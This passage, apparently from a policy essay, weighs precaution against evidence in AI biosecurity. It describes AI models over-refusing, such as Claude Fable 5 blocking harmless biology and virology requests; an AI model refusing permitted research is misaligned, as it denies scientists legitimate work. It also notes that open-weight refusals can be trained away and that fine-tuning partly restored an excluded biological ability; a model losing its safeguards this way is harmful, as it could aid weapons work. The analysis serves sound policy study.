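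An open-weight model permanently raises the baseline, because its developer cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) claims that Beam, a recent open-weight model with about 501 billion parameters, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, the highest rate in the company's comparison of leading open-weight models. But users can retrain such a model to remove its refusals, so assessors should judge it by what it can do without its safeguards. Difficulty matters more for these models because the remaining barriers have to provide nearly all of the protection.

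Many specialised biological tools are also open. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 57 leading tools in which 61.5% of those classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Developers sometimes leave hazardous data out of a model's training, but this is not enough by itself. In one case, researchers trained a biological model further and partly restored an ability its developers had tried to exclude. The restored ability was modest, and none of this shows that a novice could use such a tool to make a weapon.

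### Whether to wait for better evidence

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that before regulating AI, governments should study how scientists actually use it, what goes wrong and how they deal with it. The US National Academies or the National Institutes of Health could work with scientists to do this. Though she doesn't claim that AI is harmless, she worries that rules based on the worst case may hold back useful research without stopping an attack. She cites several biosecurity projects after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as costly and ineffective.

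In the meantime, she would rely on treaty inspections and export controls, with more help for countries whose controls are weak. These measures work whichever AI model a group uses, but they would do less against a few people with access to an ordinary laboratory.

People who favour precaution worry that the evidence will come too late. Brent and McKelvey want tests that cover every part of a project that AI could help with, but warn that better tests may still not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Human trials are slow and have been rare. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, had reported a human trial. Participants in that trial worked in groups of eight to ten and had up to two days to write a plan, so it did not test laboratory work. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of Anthropic's decision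 on Mythos 5.1, points out that the company depends on tests that take a lot of human labour.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for strong evidence. The report also notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

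Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that, in internal tests, Claude Opus 4 had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards without being sure that the model had crossed the company's threshold. An essay on gentic.news argues that when tests are incomplete, companies will tend to find that a model has not crossed a threshold. It proposes intermediate warning levels that would trigger some precautions earlier. These levels would help most with a threshold like CB-2, where models keep improving but nobody has said how much improvement would be too much.

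Precautions hinder some legitimate research. OpenAI withholds detailed laboratory instructions from the general public, and says in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it will err on the side of caution. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because it had been blocking too much harmless work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model still refused virology and toxicology requests. Its successor, Fable 5.2, blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 but still blocks most biology research tasks. The less capable Opus 5 answers the requests that Fable 5.2 blocks, and organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which has looser restrictions.

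These harms can be as large as the benefits. Suppose AI adds 840 expected deaths a year, as in the central estimate above, and safeguards prevent half of them, or 420. If the same safeguards delayed by one month a treatment that saves 5,000 lives a year, about 417 people would die because of the delay. The treatment is hypothetical, and nobody has measured how much research these restrictions delay. But an assessment that counts only the deaths safeguards prevent will make almost any restriction look worthwhile.

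Safeguards also reduce risk only while they are running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes an 11-month gap in the filters, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. The company took a less favourable view of its own safety than it had in February. The estimate of risk had to change even though the gap had not made the models more capable or biological work easier.

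The case for precaution is strongest when a decision is hard to reverse. Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's filters once it saw that they blocked too much, but a developer that releases a model's weights cannot take them back. Companies and governments could therefore ask for more evidence before an open release than before a hosted one. Programmes that give verified scientists access to the strongest models could supply the evidence that Ouagrham-Gormley wants, if the scientists agreed to let researchers study their work. Researchers would learn more about trained people, for whom the evidence is weakest, than about novices.

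Some defences also take a long time to build. The RAND report proposes nine overlapping measures, including a way for AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to combine warning signs that look like noise to each one alone. It estimates that the hardest measures would take more than four years, and several would work less well if the United States acted alone. A government that waits for conclusive evidence before starting these measures would rely on the existing barriers for at least that long.
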